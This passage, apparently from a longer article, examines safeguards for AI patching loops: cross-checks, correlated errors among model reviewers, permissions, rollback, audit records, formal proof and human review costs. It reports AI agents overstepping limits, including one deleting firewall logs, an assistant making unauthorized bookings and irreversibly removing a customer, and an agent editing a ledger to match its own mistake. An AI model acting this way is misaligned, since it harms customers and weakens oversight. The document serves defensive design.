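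Wheeler proved that the method works under certain conditions and demonstrated it on four compilers, one of them deliberately corrupted. The second compiler must be able to compile the source code and must not have a flaw that affects the result in the same way as a flaw in the suspect compiler. The suspect compiler's source code must describe a program that always gives the same output for the same input. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source code, so people still have to review that code for faults.

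Engineers can use this check on the compilers in a repair loop, but not directly on a language model that writes patches. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a mismatch would not prove corruption. It also has no readable source code that fully determines its behavior. Engineers can instead have a second model review the patches, but this is a weaker check because two language models can easily make the same ordinary mistake, whereas an unrelated compiler is very unlikely to contain Thompson's flaw by chance.

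### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

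Newer models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together. By their formula, the three judges provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges.

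Such correlations limit what a second reviewer can add. If two reviewers miss harmful patches at rates p and q, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both miss a share of

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Suppose the first reviewer misses 10% of harmful patches, and the loop installs a patch only if both reviewers approve. Each reviewer also wrongly rejects good patches as often as it misses harmful ones:

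| Second reviewer | Its error rate | Correlation | Harmful patches installed | Good patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10% | 10% |
| Equally good, independent | 10% | 0 | 1% | 19% |
| Equally good, with the overlap of the three leading models | 10% | 0.56 | 6% | 14% |
| Much weaker, with different errors | 34% | 0.07 | 4.4% | 40% |

The last row uses the average error rate of the small open models that Hossain and colleagues tested, and the correlation between those models' errors and the errors of leading models. The weaker reviewer stops more harmful patches than the strong reviewer with similar errors, but the loop then rejects two fifths of the good patches. These correlations come from judging written responses, so they may differ for code.

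Experiments on code also found shared errors. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of a missile-defense program from the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions drew the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

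Voting still helped, reducing average failures from 387 inputs for single versions to 131 for groups of three. But one very poor version accounts for 218 of the 387-input average, and most of the groups that never failed contained at least two flawless versions. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs, so voting mainly removed unusual errors and left shared ones. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) that a vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would allow, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

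A model may be especially bad at reviewing its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and all six were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. In *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models and found that checks by a model from a different family improved results more than self-checks.

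When a second model reviews the work, it is hard to tell whether any improvement comes from using a different model or a better one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by that Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not clearly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4. A reviewer based on the same model can also help if it has new evidence, for example from looking up a source or recalculating a disputed value (*VeriHarness*, 2026).

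### Limits on what a loop can change

The loop should not be able to edit its own reference. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by several countries' cybersecurity agencies, describes a patching agent that can write to any file. An employee asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs," and it deletes the logs. In the invented shop, the agent needed write access to the refund code but only read access to the policy, ledger and tests. With those permissions, it could not have changed the ledger to match its own mistake. The drawback is that a person has to correct the reference when it is wrong.

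A limit on the size of each change makes repairs easier to review and less likely to damage other code. But it can encourage an agent to block a crash where it occurs and leave its cause elsewhere in the code unfixed. An agent that needs a larger change should therefore be able to request one.

Limiting the number of unsupervised cycles gives people a chance to find errors before many accumulate. If 2% of repairs do damage that the validator misses, the chance of at least one such repair is 9.6% in five repairs and 33% in twenty. In the earlier security experiment, most of the improvements came in the first three rounds, so a low limit may prevent few improvements. However, some faults will have to wait until a reviewer is available.

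### Staged release, rollback and records

In a staged release, engineers first install a repair for a small share of users. Suppose a shop processes 50,000 refunds a day and tries a repair on 1% of them. If the repair gets one refund in 1,000 wrong, the trial has to run for six days to have a 95% chance of producing even one wrong refund, and somebody still has to notice it. Meanwhile, the original fault keeps affecting the other 99%. Staged release is therefore better at catching crashes than small, rare errors.

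If a repair goes wrong, restoring the old software may not undo the damage. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that made unauthorized bookings at an Australian gym. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal.

Rollback in the invented shop would have to cover the code, the ledger, the new test and anything the agent had stored in its memory. If an old note remained there, the agent might read it and make the same repair again. The shop would have to correct the ledger entry by entry, because restoring last month's copy would erase a month of sales. It would also have to pay customers the missing cents. Engineers should rehearse the rollback on a copy of the system, which takes staff time and storage.

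Some actions can't be undone. TechInformed reports that the joint guide recommends human approval for actions that are hard to reverse and for any request to delete logs.

A good record links each repair to the alert that triggered it, the diagnosis, the exact change, the test results and the person who approved it. It also identifies the versions of the model and the reference. If an alert later proves false, engineers can find every repair based on it. In the shop, such a record would have shown that the ledger repair relied on code the agent itself had changed a month earlier. Detailed logs don't always serve this purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that they can be too large and repetitive for useful oversight.

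Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has added several of these safeguards to its AI technical standard for government agencies, including continuous monitoring for drift, rollback to the last known safe state, and rules for tracing and deleting what AI agents store in memory. These additions are best-practice guidance for those agencies, and the joint guide also consists of recommendations, so neither creates a general legal duty for companies.

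### What formal proof can guarantee

Tests check particular inputs, but a formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. If a loop installs only repairs that come with a valid proof, no installed repair can violate the specification, even if an unreliable model wrote the repair. This guarantee depends on the proof checker, the specification and assumptions about the system the program runs on.

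The specification can be too weak. The shop's tests required only that no refund exceed the payment. An agent could prove this for code that always rounds down, and customers would still lose a cent. That code would fail a better specification, which would require the refunds for all returned items to add up to exactly what the customer paid.

Specifications can also be ambiguous. The missile-defense specification did not make clear which of two ways to compare angles was right, and the two gave different results near the limits. A proof can't settle this, so someone has to decide what the program should do.

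Many tasks, such as giving a customer helpful advice, have no complete specification. Engineers can still prove narrower properties, for example that an agent can't issue a refund without a matching order. They need tests and human judgment for the rest, and any behavior that the proven properties don't cover can still drift.

### Human review and the cost of waiting

Strict safeguards leave some faults unrepaired for longer. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, write that language models can find vulnerabilities and generate patches faster than any human team can. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software, has reported tens of thousands of bugs. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, point out that finding more vulnerabilities adds to the work of the maintainers who must fix them. If 100 patches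 arrive each week and maintainers can carefully review 60, the backlog reaches 400 after ten weeks, unless they start to review patches less carefully.

Whether a repair should wait for review depends on the cost of the delay. Let w be the chance that the patch is harmful, c the share of harmful patches that a reviewer catches, and H the damage a harmful patch does. The unrepaired fault costs L per day, and review takes D days. Ignoring the reviewer's time, waiting is worthwhile if

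w × c × H > L × D

Suppose a fault costs $500 a day and review takes three days, so waiting for review costs $1,500. If 20% of patches are harmful, each harmful patch does $5,000 of damage and reviewers catch 80% of them, review prevents $800 of damage on average, so the shop should install the patch immediately and review it afterward. If a harmful patch would do $20,000 of damage, review prevents $3,200, and the shop should wait. A patch that introduces a silent error can do that much damage even if the error costs little per day, because it may continue for years.

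Engineers can let a loop install simple, reversible repairs on its own and save human attention for the rest. Wheeler notes that AI can be especially good at fixes to one line or a few adjacent lines. But PatchBench has 213 tasks, 67 of which no agent could solve. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organizations to start with lower-risk uses and expand agents' autonomy later.

An urgent fault may need a temporary repair, such as switching off the affected feature, before anyone can review the repair. Engineers can give it an expiry date so that it doesn't become permanent by default. When that date passes, the system should alert an engineer and leave the repair in place until the engineer decides whether to keep it, because removing it automatically could bring the fault back.
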